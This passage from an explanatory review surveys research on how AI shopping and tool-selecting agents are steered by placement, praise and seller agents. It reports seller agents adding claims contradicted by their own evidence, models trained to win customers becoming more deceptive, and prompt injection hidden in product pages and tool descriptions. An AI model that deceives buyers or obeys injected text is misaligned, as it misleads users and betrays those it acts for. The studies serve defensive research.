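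Prominence affected whether agents bought a product as well as whether they noticed it. In another test, the researchers moved one inferior product from its usual place to a sponsored slot near the top. Before the move, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. After the move, they opened the page in all 60 runs and bought the product 48 times.

Li and colleagues attribute many of the failures to stopping too early. They built five harder tasks with 2,112 products spread over 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol, now at high reasoning effort, found the right product in 90.0% of runs in the neutral shop. In the steered shop it failed in all 50 runs, each time stopping on the first page and buying an acceptable product that wasn't the best.

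Agents also tended to treat the measure named first in a request as more important, even though the request didn't rank them. The researchers asked for a product that was best on two measures, such as a laptop's weight and battery life, and changed only which one came first. Among the products it had inspected, the agent bought the one that was best on the first-named measure in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. A headphone buyer who asks for "comfort and battery life" may therefore get a different pair from one who asks for "battery life and comfort".

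Some agents found the right product and then misread its price. In a test of late fees alone, the search results showed the price of a basic version, and only the product page showed the price of the version the user wanted. GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model than Sol, bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs, always the one with the late fee.

### Whether stronger models are harder to steer

In CAVEAT's retail shop, newer and larger models resisted steering better. At low reasoning effort, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never bought the right product in the steered version, while GPT-5.5 did so 11.7% of the time. Within the GPT-5.6 family, the success rate was zero for Luna, 11.7% for Terra and 51.7% for Sol.

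More reasoning also helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached 90.0% in the same shop at high effort. But GPT-5.5 stayed at about 50% at both medium and high effort, and Sol still did poorly in the shop with 88 pages despite the extra reasoning. A service that runs its shopping agent at low effort to save money may leave its users easier to steer than the model's best results suggest.

Other studies disagree on whether larger models are harder to steer. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models, all released between August 2025 and August 2026, on bookings and purchases with six options each. The larger models were generally more faithful to the user. Google's smallest Gemma 4 model chose the correct option in 24% of scenarios, and the largest did so in 90%. These scores include scenarios without any steering, so some of the difference is due to ordinary competence. Liu notes that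 DECEPTICON, an earlier benchmark of manipulative web design, found larger models more susceptible.

Sponsored listings barely affected choices in Liu's test, even though one variant moved a more expensive product to the top and labelled it "Best match for you". The task may explain why this result differs from CAVEAT's. Liu's agents were told to choose the cheapest option that met the user's requirements, and they had only six options to check. CAVEAT's agents had about 70 products to search in a standard task. Placement probably matters less when an agent has a clear rule and few enough products to check them all.

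There is less evidence on whether newer models still respond to badges and sales copy. In a poster version of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report testing Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. They found the same general pattern, in which endorsements helped, the "Sponsored" label hurt and the best position varied by model. Rewritten descriptions could still raise market share substantially, but the poster includes no figures to compare with the older results. Even a stronger model might respond to a best-seller claim, since a true one is useful evidence.

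### What the defences achieve

Advice in the prompt helps a little. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Terra to keep to the user's stated goal, search widely and check the evidence before buying, its success rate in CAVEAT's steered retail shop rose from 11.7% to 30.0%. Building the same advice into the software that runs the agent helped much more. In that version, the agent must write a fixed list of the user's limits and preferences before browsing. Before buying, it can call a tool that requires it to argue, with evidence from the shop, that it has searched enough and that no missing fact could change the decision.

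With this system, Terra reached 66.7%. On the five hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from zero to 80.0% with the full system, but only to 13.3% with the prompt alone. Most of that improvement came from the checking tool, which reached 66.7% without the written list, while the list alone reached 6.7%. Runs took 2.6 times as long as usual with the full system and 2.2 times as long with the prompt alone, so extra time alone does not explain the gain.

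Weaker models benefited less. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model small enough to appeal to people who want to run an agent privately, reached 4.2% with the same system on 16 retail tasks. After Li and colleagues trained it on examples and corrections from GPT-5.6 Sol, it reached 22.9%. Liu tried a checklist of rules on two models and, separately, a filter that removed promotional labels, banners and reviews from the agent's view. Neither raised overall success by more than 9 points, but that score also covers privacy and consent, which hiding a sales banner would do little to improve.

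Defending an agent is harder when the seller controls the evidence. In CAVEAT, the true facts were still available in the shop, so an agent could find the right product by looking further. In Wen and colleagues' test, the sources had been rewritten to make a flawed product look sound, so reading them more carefully may only reveal more of the seller's claims. *SafeGEO* reports that defensive prompts and structured checks of the evidence reduced the promotion of flawed products by up to 39.2%, but agents still did worse than before the rewriting.

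## How tool descriptions compete to be called by agents

Agents choose software as well as products. To send an email, check the weather or search a shop's catalogue, an agent calls a tool, a program usually written by someone else. Many tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A provider offers one or more tools on an MCP server, which sends the agent each tool's name, description and required inputs. The model reads these listings and calls a tool. According to *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), existing software loads all the listings into the model's context, so every extra tool leaves less room for the task.

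A model can't see the program behind a tool, so when two tools take the same inputs, it has to choose between them almost entirely by their providers' descriptions. Providers gain traffic whenever an agent calls their tool, so the description is an advertisement as well as a manual. Anyone can publish one in a tool registry, a directory where providers describe tools that agents can call. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) reports 24,135 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026, up from 16,548 39 days earlier. Tools compete only where an agent can reach two that do the same job, but that becomes more likely as registries grow.

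### What edits and praise are worth

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models a request and two copies of the tool it required, with an edited description on one copy. They ran each test in both orders. When the edit called the tool the most effective one for its purpose, GPT-4.1 used the edited copy correctly in 79.5% of cases and the original in 18.0%. Saying that the tool was "actively maintained" worked about as well. A claim of 100,000 users gave a much smaller lead, 57.9% to 45.0%. (The model could call both copies.)

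Combining six kinds of edit widened the gap, with the edited tool used 75.6% of the time and the original 6.2%. This ratio is the basis for the paper's claim that edited tools get over ten times more usage. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used each copy about 47% of the time, averaged over both orderings of the tools. The edits therefore raised the tool's own usage by about 60%, and most of the tenfold difference comes from the drop in the original's usage, from about 47% to 6.2%.

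The combined edit also told the model to call the tool whenever possible, a command closer to prompt injection than to advertising. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested ordinary praise separately. In each trial, a model received one request and two listings and had to call exactly one tool. Both listings described the tool's function in the same words, but one also included praise or a checkable specification. Neutral filler kept their lengths similar, and every trial ran with the listings in both orders. A script confirmed that the praise contained no numbers, units or words about capabilities.

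The main tests used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, and Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance. Wang tested nano on 11 applications, such as weather and email, but mini on only three because of the budget. The table shows how many percentage points the tool gained from each addition.

| Added to one listing | Nano | Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Superlative, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool" | +31 | +39 |
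| Popularity, such as "A popular weather forecast tool among agent developers" | +18 | +16 |
| Authority, such as "Vouched for by well-known software architects" | +7 | +24 |
| Promised outcome, such as "Leave your users delighted" | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | +44 | +43 |
| Specification, such as "Forecast grid resolution 9 km" | +28 | +40 |

All four kinds of praise together raised the share of trials in which nano chose the tool from 53% to 96%, and mini's share from 47% to 90%, which leaves little room for a larger effect. The gains of seven points or less may be due to chance. A specification did no better than a single superlative, and for nano it did clearly worse than all four kinds of praise together.

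The model can't check the 9 km figure when it chooses a tool, and a provider can invent a number as easily as a compliment. Still, the specification deserves somewhat more trust, because a user could later catch a false figure, while nobody can disprove "world-class". In an earlier exploratory test on four models, adding invented statistics and endorsements to praise lowered the overall choice rate by only 2 points. But three of the models already picked the praised tool almost every time, so the test could hardly have detected a benefit from lying.

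As in the shopping tests, order mattered a lot. Given identical listings, both small models picked the first one about 86% of the time and the second about 14%, a gap of 72 points. This gap isn't directly comparable with the 43-point gain from praise, because a tool that starts with an even chance can gain at most 50 points, while the gap between two positions can reach 100. When Wang put a praised tool second and a plain one first, nano picked the praised tool 98% of the time and mini 82%.

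Wang held out three applications and tested them once, after settling on the analysis. Combining all the kinds of praise still raised the praised tool's selection rate by 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. No single kind of praise had a clear effect, but this smaller test could detect only effects of at least 16 to 26 points. Wang calls the main results provisional because two independent raters have not yet checked the praise for hidden factual claims.

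### When praise hides a limit

If two tools do the same job equally well, the user loses little when praise in a tool's description sways the agent's choice. Wang therefore also added praise to the descriptions of tools that could not do what the user asked. In one case, the user wanted to send a newsletter to 120 subscribers in a single message. One tool allowed 500 recipients, and the other allowed three but was described as the finest email tool anywhere. The table shows how often nano picked the inadequate tool, with and without the full set of praise.

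| What the task needed | Inadequate tool's limit | Other tool's limit | Picked without praise | Picked with praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 300 MB file | 5 MB | 2 GB | 50% | 80% |
| 15 search sources | 5 | 20 | 8% | 68% |
| 40 people at a meeting | 5 | 100 | 5% | 35% |
| 120 email recipients | 3 | 500 | 0% | 20% |
| Average | | | 16% | 51% |

Without praise, most errors occurred in file handling. In the other three applications, praise raised the error rate from about 4% to 41%. Nano did worst where it had to compare megabytes with gigabytes or where the tool fell only ten results short, but four applications are too few to establish the cause. Wang tested mini only on search and meetings. Praise raised its error rate from 0% to 43% in search and had no effect in meetings.

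Neither model ever picked a tool for the wrong language or region, however much praise its description contained. For example, neither used a US-only weather service for a forecast in Nairobi. This may not hold for all models, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked a tool with the wrong coverage in 18% of trials in the exploratory tests.

Wang separated numbers from languages and regions only after seeing the data. The planned analysis combined them and showed a smaller increase for nano, from 6% to 18%. But the pattern recurred in two of the applications held back until the end, where praise raised nano's errors over numeric limits from 5% to 31%. Mini made no such errors there.

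### Structured fields, labels and warnings

Wang then moved the limits from the prose into structured fields, each with its own heading. The email listing, for example, had one field for what the tool did and another for its maximum number of recipients. A second version kept the praise in a "provider description" field. The table shows how often each model picked the tool that could do the job, across the four applications with numeric limits.

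| How the listings presented the limit | Nano | Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, with praise on the inadequate tool | 49% | 89% |
| Fields, with the praise in a separate field | 75% | 87% |
| Fields, without praise | 88% | 100% |

When descriptions were ordinary prose without praise, nano already chose correctly 84% of the time. Fields therefore helped it mainly by weakening the effect of praise, and a registry could get most of the benefit by removing the praise. For mini, removing the praise was the only change that helped. Fields without praise also shrank nano's order gap on these tasks from 71 points to 20. Nano did better when the capable tool came second, which is the reverse of the usual order effect.

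A "Sponsored" label had a smaller effect. In the exploratory study, it lowered the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points in four of the five models, but most of them still preferred that tool. The label barely affected DeepSeek-V3. A warning in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, said that some tools were commercial partners. It had a noticeable effect only on Claude, lowering the share by 12 points.

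Sales language influenced Claude less than the other three models tested. Without labels or warnings, Claude chose the listing with more sales language 68% of the time, and DeepSeek chose it about 95% of the time. No single kind of praise affected Claude, and given two neutral listings, it picked the first only 21% of the time. When one of five tools had sales copy, Claude chose that tool in 47% of trials, while the other three models chose it every time. The percentages for sales copy probably overstate the effect of praise, because the copy was also longer and mentioned capabilities, and because Wang chose applications that had previously shown large effects.

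Based on these results, Wang recommends that registries list each tool's limits in fields, hide sales text from agents and randomize the order of tools. Nobody has tested these three measures together in a full registry. Providers fill in the fields, and Wang didn't test whether a registry could verify what they enter.

### What providers write today

Many real descriptions are inaccurate, which is a more basic problem than excessive praise. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with program code for 10,831 MCP servers collected in March 2025. It found 3,449 cases in which a description gave the wrong meaning for an input and 572 in which it claimed something the program didn't do. A language model made the comparisons, so some of these may be false alarms. The paper attributes the defects to developers who write the code first and the description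 last.

Fixing such defects can also get a tool called more often. The same researchers took ten groups of five real servers that did the same job and corrected one description in each group. GPT-4o-mini then chose the corrected server 72% of the time. They compared this with the 20% expected from an even split, not with the server's share before the correction, so the real gain is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that an honest provider can compete by stating clearly what a tool does and when to use it.

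Most providers do not appear to be tuning their descriptions yet. Afsar cites a study by Bharti of 19,099 servers, in which only 8.6% had their descriptions rewritten over 89 days. In Afsar's random sample, no two authors had nearly identical tool descriptions, so there is no sign of a common sales template. But that comparison covered whole descriptions and could miss a single promotional claim that many of them shared.

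Paid advertising is also rare. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) found evidence of it on 0.57% of 101,363 MCP servers that anyone could query. This is a minimum, since they could not see inside servers that require a login. Most of the advertising they studied appears in the results a tool returns after an agent calls it. A shopping tool might put a paid product first or add a link that earns its operator a commission.

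Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads that Pouryousef and colleagues collected had an explicit sponsored label, which could make an agent more cautious, and 64.9% of the links concealed where they led. The operators of about half the servers that returned ads had inserted the ads themselves, so a rule that covered only advertising networks would miss many ads. Pouryousef and colleagues propose structured fields in MCP results that mark each ad and give the advertiser, the reason for showing the ad and the link's destination. The user's software could then display this information even if the model left it out of its answer.

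However, providers often leave optional fields empty. MCP has fields for whether a tool only reads data or can also delete it, but Afsar found that 58.8% of tools in the sample had none of these fields filled in. Providers filled them in for either all of a server's tools or none, so a registry that wants agents to compare limits would probably have to require those fields.

### The lemons argument

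In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was used cars, some of which are "lemons". Suppose a good email tool is worth 10 cents a call to users and costs its provider 7 cents to run, while a poor one is worth 2 cents and costs 1 cent. If half the tools are good and users can't tell which, they will pay at most 6 cents a call, the average value. At that price, providers of good tools lose money and leave. Only poor tools remain, even though users would have paid 8 cents for a good one.

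Wang suggests, in a single sentence, that a registry may become uninformative if nobody can verify its descriptions. Praise is easy to write, and good and bad providers have the same reason to add it. In Wang's model of two competing providers, praise is worth adding for nano's traffic even if it costs up to 92% of what an equal share of that traffic would earn. Once every provider has added it, an agent can't use words like "world-class" to judge which tool is better.

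Akerlof's buyers know they can't judge quality, so they offer less for every car. The models in these experiments instead favored tools with flattering descriptions, so a provider that spent its money on a better tool rather than a better description could lose calls even to a tool that didn't work. Some failures are easy to detect. An email tool that rejects 117 of 120 recipients may return an error, and the agent can try another tool. A poor weather forecast returns no error, and an agent that keeps no record of past calls can make the same choice again.

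Descriptions would become more informative if someone other than the provider checked them. A registry could test a stated recipient limit by sending a message, and even checking whether a server starts would help. When Afsar tried to start 400 randomly chosen servers, 37.5% failed for reasons other than a missing package or login, although Afsar tried each only once.

Faghih and colleagues doubt that making models less sensitive to wording would be enough, because nothing ensures that a description matches what the tool does. They suggest giving agents records of how tools have behaved for other agents, collected by a trusted third party or a decentralized system. These records would have to show whether calls succeeded, because a simple count of calls would favour tools that had already gained traffic from praise or a place at the top of the list. Even good new tools would start with no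 record.

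## What happens when seller agents face buyer agents

A product listing is the same for every agent that reads it. A seller with its own agent can also answer questions, make an offer for a particular order and rewrite the listing when sales fall. This gives the seller more ways to persuade, but it lets the buyer's agent ask about things the listing leaves out. A headphone shopper's agent could ask a maker whether it measured the 31-hour battery life with noise cancelling on, then ask ten other makers the same question.

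### How Magentic Marketplace works

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market to study such conversations. Nearly all of them work at Microsoft, and they include Rothschild and Mobius, who had predicted that agents would make attention less scarce. The customers are fictional, and so are the businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or contractors. The smaller market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one has 100 and 300. A purchase takes five steps:

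1. A buyer agent receives a request, such as a crispy flautas plate from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music.
2. It searches a directory, which returns the names and descriptions of businesses.
3. It sends messages to the businesses it chooses, and their seller agents reply with details such as menus and amenities.
4. A seller agent sends a proposal that lists items, quantities and prices.
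5. The buyer agent pays for a proposal, which completes the purchase.

The customer's gain from a purchase is

$$U = V \times F - P$$

where *P* is the price and *V* is the value of a suitable order, set at twice the average price of the items requested. *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Suppose the flautas plate costs $11 on average, so that a suitable order is worth $22. An agent that pays $10 at the right restaurant gains $12 for its customer. If it pays $10 at a restaurant without live music, the customer loses $10.

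Bansal and colleagues added up these gains and compared the total with the maximum, reached when every customer buys from the cheapest business that meets the whole request. When the directory gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the maximum. Agents did worse when they had to write their own queries for a keyword search, but most of the proprietary models still did better than a rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu, regardless of amenities. This suggests that the sellers' replies gave them useful information.

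Total gains fell when the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but the extra messages did not improve its purchases.

### The first offer usually wins

Buyer agents also tended to accept whichever proposal arrived first. Across the models and both kinds of business, the first proposal won 60% to 100% of the time, and the third almost never won. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, but the advantage was smaller when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5.

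The ratio also doesn't show how much worse a fast seller's offer can be and still be chosen. Measuring that would take a test like the one for price-equivalents, in which researchers lower the price of the later offer until the agent chooses it half the time. Taking the first of three equally good offers leaves the customer no worse off, which may be why GPT-4.1 still came close to the best total when it had only good matches to choose from. With 100 search results, more of the early offers come from unsuitable businesses. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the loss from having more choice.

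Order mattered much less when agents could see the options side by side. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, whatever its place in the search results. Requiring agents to collect several proposals before paying might therefore reduce the first-offer advantage, though the experiments did not test such a rule.

Bansal and colleagues also gave some businesses deceptive descriptions, including fake awards, invented customer numbers, warnings about food poisoning at nearby restaurants, and two kinds of prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these, and GPT-4.1 resisted almost as well. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the sales talk but was vulnerable to the stronger prompt injection in the restaurant market. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid a business more often when it claimed false credentials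 or popularity. These two models and GPT-4o often sent every payment to businesses that used prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of two models that took the first offer every time in some tests, so an agent that resists sales talk can still be a careless shopper.

### When a platform and its sellers exploit the same bias

Nobody in Magentic Marketplace learned from one purchase to the next. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a market in which the platform and the sellers do learn. The platform controls how products appear, and six sellers control their own descriptions. The buyer agent is a formula that gives each product *i* a score:

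$$U_i = 0.15\,q_i - 0.30\,p_i + B_i$$

Here *q* is quality, *p* is price and *B* is a bonus for the agent's biases. A product's bonus includes 0.90 for being in the top three, another 0.40 for being first, 1.20 for a badge, and up to 1.50 for a manipulative description, which works best in a prominent position. The same kind of choice model that Allouah and colleagues fitted to their mock shop converts the scores into purchase probabilities.

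In each round, the platform decides how much its ranking depends on quality and how much on sellers' payments. It also awards badges and can add a decoy, a poor option that makes another product look better. Each seller decides how manipulative to make its description and how much to bid for a high position. The platform and sellers learn by trial and error, repeating the choices that earned them the most. Affonso ran the market 100 times, for 20,000 rounds each time, and measured consumer surplus, the quality of the chosen product minus its price. The table compares the results with those of a market that ranks by quality and has honest descriptions.

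| Who learns | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Sellers only, with ranking by quality | +9.6% |
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | −37.1% |

When only the sellers learned, customers gained. Affonso attributes this to better products earning more per sale, which lets their sellers put more into persuasive descriptions. This changed when the platform sold the top positions in its ranking, because the seller of the worst product could buy one and use its description to get more sales from it. That seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

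The platform and the sellers never communicate or agree on anything. The platform finds that ranking by bids is profitable, and the sellers find the same of manipulative text in prominent positions. Neither has to know that the buyer agent is biased. Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion" because the parties are at different levels of the market and do not compete with each other. The combined harm was 19.7 percentage points greater than expected from the two effects separately. With an unbiased buyer agent, this excess fell to 0.7 points.

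These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The formula gives quality and price so little weight that, before any bonuses, the agent's odds of buying the best product are only about 5% higher than for the worst, while moving a product from fourth place to first multiplies its odds by 3.7. The effect of position varies among real models. In Allouah's mock shop, moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds by about 3.4 with Claude Sonnet 4 but only 1.4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Affonso's buyer must also choose one of the six products in every round, and the platform earns money only from the winning seller's bid. A real marketplace can lose customers by selling bad products, so it has a reason for restraint that Affonso's platform lacks.

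The platform-only result is also hard to explain. Sellers in that version bid nothing, so under the published formula the platform earns zero however it ranks the products and has nothing to learn from. The 27.0% loss, and the claim that the combined harm exceeds the sum of the separate harms, are therefore less reliable than the 37.1% loss when both sides learn.

### Training a model to win customers

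Sellers can also train the model that writes for them. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. For each product, a model wrote two pitches, and 20 customers with different personalities, all simulated by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. One method trained the model on the winning pitches, and the other also trained it to predict the customers' comments.

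GPT-4o checked the pitches for claims that misrepresented the product. The table shows how often each trained model beat its untrained version with simulated customers and how many of the trained model's pitches GPT-4o flagged. A win rate of 50% is a tie.

| Model and training | Contests won | Flagged before training | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
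| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The paper's best-known claim, that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, combines figures from different rows of a table. The 6.3-point gain is in the first row, where misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, and the 14.0% rise is in the second. The 14.0% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. That is small next to the variation in GPT-4o's checks of the untrained model, which flagged between 1.76% and 2.54% of the same pitches in three passes.

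El and Zou ran similar tests with simulated voters and social media users, and found that competition often made the models less truthful. After training on speeches and comments, Llama won 54.9% of its election contests, and the share of its campaign messages with disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where the trained model won 57.5% of contests and the share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's posts also became more popular, but their disinformation rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

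Simulated customers never receive the product, so they can't return it or leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real people may also know more about a subject and penalize made-up claims. They tested one of the trained Llama models on people, who preferred its description to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The gain in persuasion therefore carried over to people, at least in what they said they would buy, but the test doesn't show that false claims caused the gain, because few of the pitches contained any. El and Zou argue that simulated customers are a fair test for a future in which the buyer is also a language model. But a buyer agent that can search and ask questions would be harder to fool than one that only reads two pitches.

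### Seller agents that rewrite their own listings

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether seller agents would exaggerate without special training. They took 20 tools from a real online store, ten that collect data from Amazon and ten that collect data from Instagram. They ran every tool in advance, so they knew which ones could answer each of 360 questions per platform. One Amazon tool answered 92% of the questions, and four answered none.

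Each tool had a seller agent, which saw an example of the tool's output, every rival's description and how often buyers had chosen each tool. Its only instruction was to get its tool selected more often. Each round, the seller agent could rewrite its tool's description, and then buyer agents running Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol chose tools from the descriptions alone. Tang and colleagues repeated this with five different models as the sellers.

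All five models added claims, including some about data that their tools usually failed to return. With four of them, buyers did about as well as before. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied the wording of popular rivals until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart and chose largely by position in the list. Their success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, where choosing at random would give 28%, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram. By the end, Gemini's Amazon descriptions contained an average of 4.7 claims that the seller's own evidence contradicted, compared with at most 0.8 for the other models.

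Sellers of good tools could lose sales even when buyers were no worse off. In seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform, the most capable tool's share of sales fell by at least ten percentage points. With the four milder seller models, those sales went to other capable tools.

The buyers, however, could not protect themselves by asking questions, trying a tool before committing to it or remembering which ones had failed. Tang and colleagues also hid prices, names and usage counts so that any change would come from the descriptions. A buyer that kept a record of failed calls could have stopped choosing the four useless tools, however they were described.

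### A week of real trades

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested trade in real goods between agents. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade their belongings, and the company gave each agent $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes. The agents then bargained over the company's chat system for a week without consulting the employees, one of whom ended up with the same model of snowboard he already owned. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items.

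The company also ran three other versions of the market, whose deals did not count. In two of the four versions, each person was equally likely to be represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which are large differences given the median price of $12. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

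The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect on prices.

The participants were colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and colleagues trading spare belongings have little reason to deceive one another. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive, and that businesses may have very different incentives. The results still suggest that a shopper with a cheap agent would be at a disadvantage when dealing with a retailer that can afford a better one.

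### Whether asking many sellers protects buyers

Bansal and colleagues argue that persuasive wording should matter less if a buyer's agent asks enough sellers and compares their answers. A person would have to phone each business to find out what its website leaves out, while an agent can ask with little effort. Their results partly support this, since the better models resisted false credentials and made nearly ideal purchases when they started with three good matches. Affonso's results also lend some support, because sellers' manipulation did no harm as long as the platform ranked mainly by quality.

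But agents do not yet use the advantage much. They usually contacted few businesses and took the first offer, and the one model that contacted every business did no better. The near-ideal purchases were also made in markets without deceptive descriptions, so they are not evidence that asking questions can expose deception.

Challenging a seller's claims does not help much if nobody can check them. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents compete for a client's contract in 50 scenarios. Each agent had a private profile of its true abilities, and the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the two agents said. When the agents each submitted one proposal, 84% to 94% of sessions contained at least one false claim, depending on the model. When the agents could question each other over several rounds, the range was 80% to 92%. The instructions in these tests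 did not encourage lying. However, the agents did not know the truth about their rivals, so the test does not show what would happen if the client could demand proof.

A longer conversation also gives a skilled seller more chances to persuade. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that training an agent to bargain as a seller made it less honest. One such seller's average sale price was higher than the most the buyer should have been willing to pay. A seller trained with another method made the untrained buyer more credulous.

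Buyers in a simulated market did better when they could check a seller's claim and make the seller pay if it was false. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, used GPT-4o to play both buyers and sellers. A seller earned $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 by passing off a low-quality product as a good one. In one version of the market, buyers had only ratings to judge sellers by. In the other, sellers could also back a claim with an $8 deposit, and a buyer could pay $1 to challenge it. If the claim proved false, the buyer received the deposit and the seller lost $2 on the sale.

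With ratings alone, about 13% of sales were counterfeits, meaning low-quality products sold as good ones. With deposits, 3% were. Buyers' total gains nearly doubled and sellers' profits rose by about a third, although the results varied a lot between the five runs. Deposits worked less well when sellers received messages about a price war. Sellers then averaged 8.0 counterfeit sales with deposits and 9.8 without.

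In this simulation, buyers always learned a product's true quality after paying. A headphone buyer could similarly challenge a battery claim by timing how long a charge lasts, but it would be much harder to disprove a claim that the headphones are comfortable.

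## What happens when every seller optimizes

Most of the gains described so far went to a single seller whose rivals did not change their own text. These gains may not last, because a rival that loses sales has a reason to copy the technique. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) tested what happens when rivals do copy it, using two public search engines, Bing Copilot and Perplexity, and chatbots that could call plugins, an early kind of tool.

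The search tests used prompt injection hidden in pages that promoted invented products. The size of the effects is therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary sales copy would influence agents, but such a strong technique makes the effects of competition easy to see.

Nestaas and colleagues put 50 product pages on their own website and asked the engines to search there. In one test, Bing chose between an invented camera and real ones from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm. It recommended the invented camera 34.0% of the time without the hidden text and 59.4% with it, compared with 57.9% for the real cameras. Hidden text could therefore make up for an unknown brand name once Bing was reading the page. The test doesn't show that Bing would have found the page without being told to search that site.

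A manipulator could also gain at a rival's expense. In a test with two invented cameras, Bing recommended both every time when neither page had hidden text. When one page had it, Bing recommended that page's camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Bing had already been recommending that camera every time, so the whole gap came from recommending the other one less often.

Nestaas and colleagues had the engines choose among four listings and varied how many of them carried hidden text. A seller did better by adding hidden text than by leaving it out, however many rivals had already added it. But when all four added it, they all got fewer recommendations than when none did. All four could lose because an engine doesn't have to recommend anything. On Perplexity, Claude 3 Opus often refused to make a recommendation when several pages were manipulated.

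The plugin tests gave a similar result. One news plugin was neutral and drew on many publishers, while each of the others offered a single source, such as the BBC or CNN. Claude 3 Opus normally chose the neutral plugin, but a single-source provider could change its description to get chosen instead, in some cases raising its selection rate from zero to over 90%. When several providers did this, Claude went back to the neutral plugin or chose none. GPT-4 Turbo mostly ignored the neutral plugin, so single-source providers always had a reason to manipulate their descriptions, although they were chosen less often as more of them did it. Highly exaggerated claims swayed the models without any command. Plain praise did not, although it did sway the smaller models in Wang's later tests.

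These systems have changed since Nestaas and colleagues reported the problem in March 2024, and Microsoft said it was adding protections. Martinez also notes that the tests show how sellers interfere with one another after retrieval, not where competition on the live web would end up.

### A two-seller game

Nestaas and colleagues describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if neither had. Suppose two headphone makers each earn $10,000 a month from an engine's recommendations. The table shows their monthly profits, in thousands of dollars, if one or both manipulate the engine.

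| | Rival stays honest | Rival manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| Maker stays honest | 10 each | Maker 5, rival 14 |
| Maker manipulates | Maker 14, rival 5 | 7 each |

The maker earns more by manipulating whether the rival is honest (14 instead of 10) or manipulates (7 instead of 5). Both therefore manipulate and earn 7 each, although each would earn 10 if both stayed honest.

They may be able to avoid this if they expect to compete for a long time. Suppose each stays honest until the other manipulates, and then manipulates forever. Let *δ* be the discount factor, which is the value today of a dollar earned next month. Staying honest is at least as profitable as breaking the truce when

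$$\frac{10}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 14 + \frac{7\delta}{1-\delta}$$

The left side is 10 every month. The right side is 14 in the first month and 7 in every month after that. Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 10 ≥ 14 − 7*δ*, so

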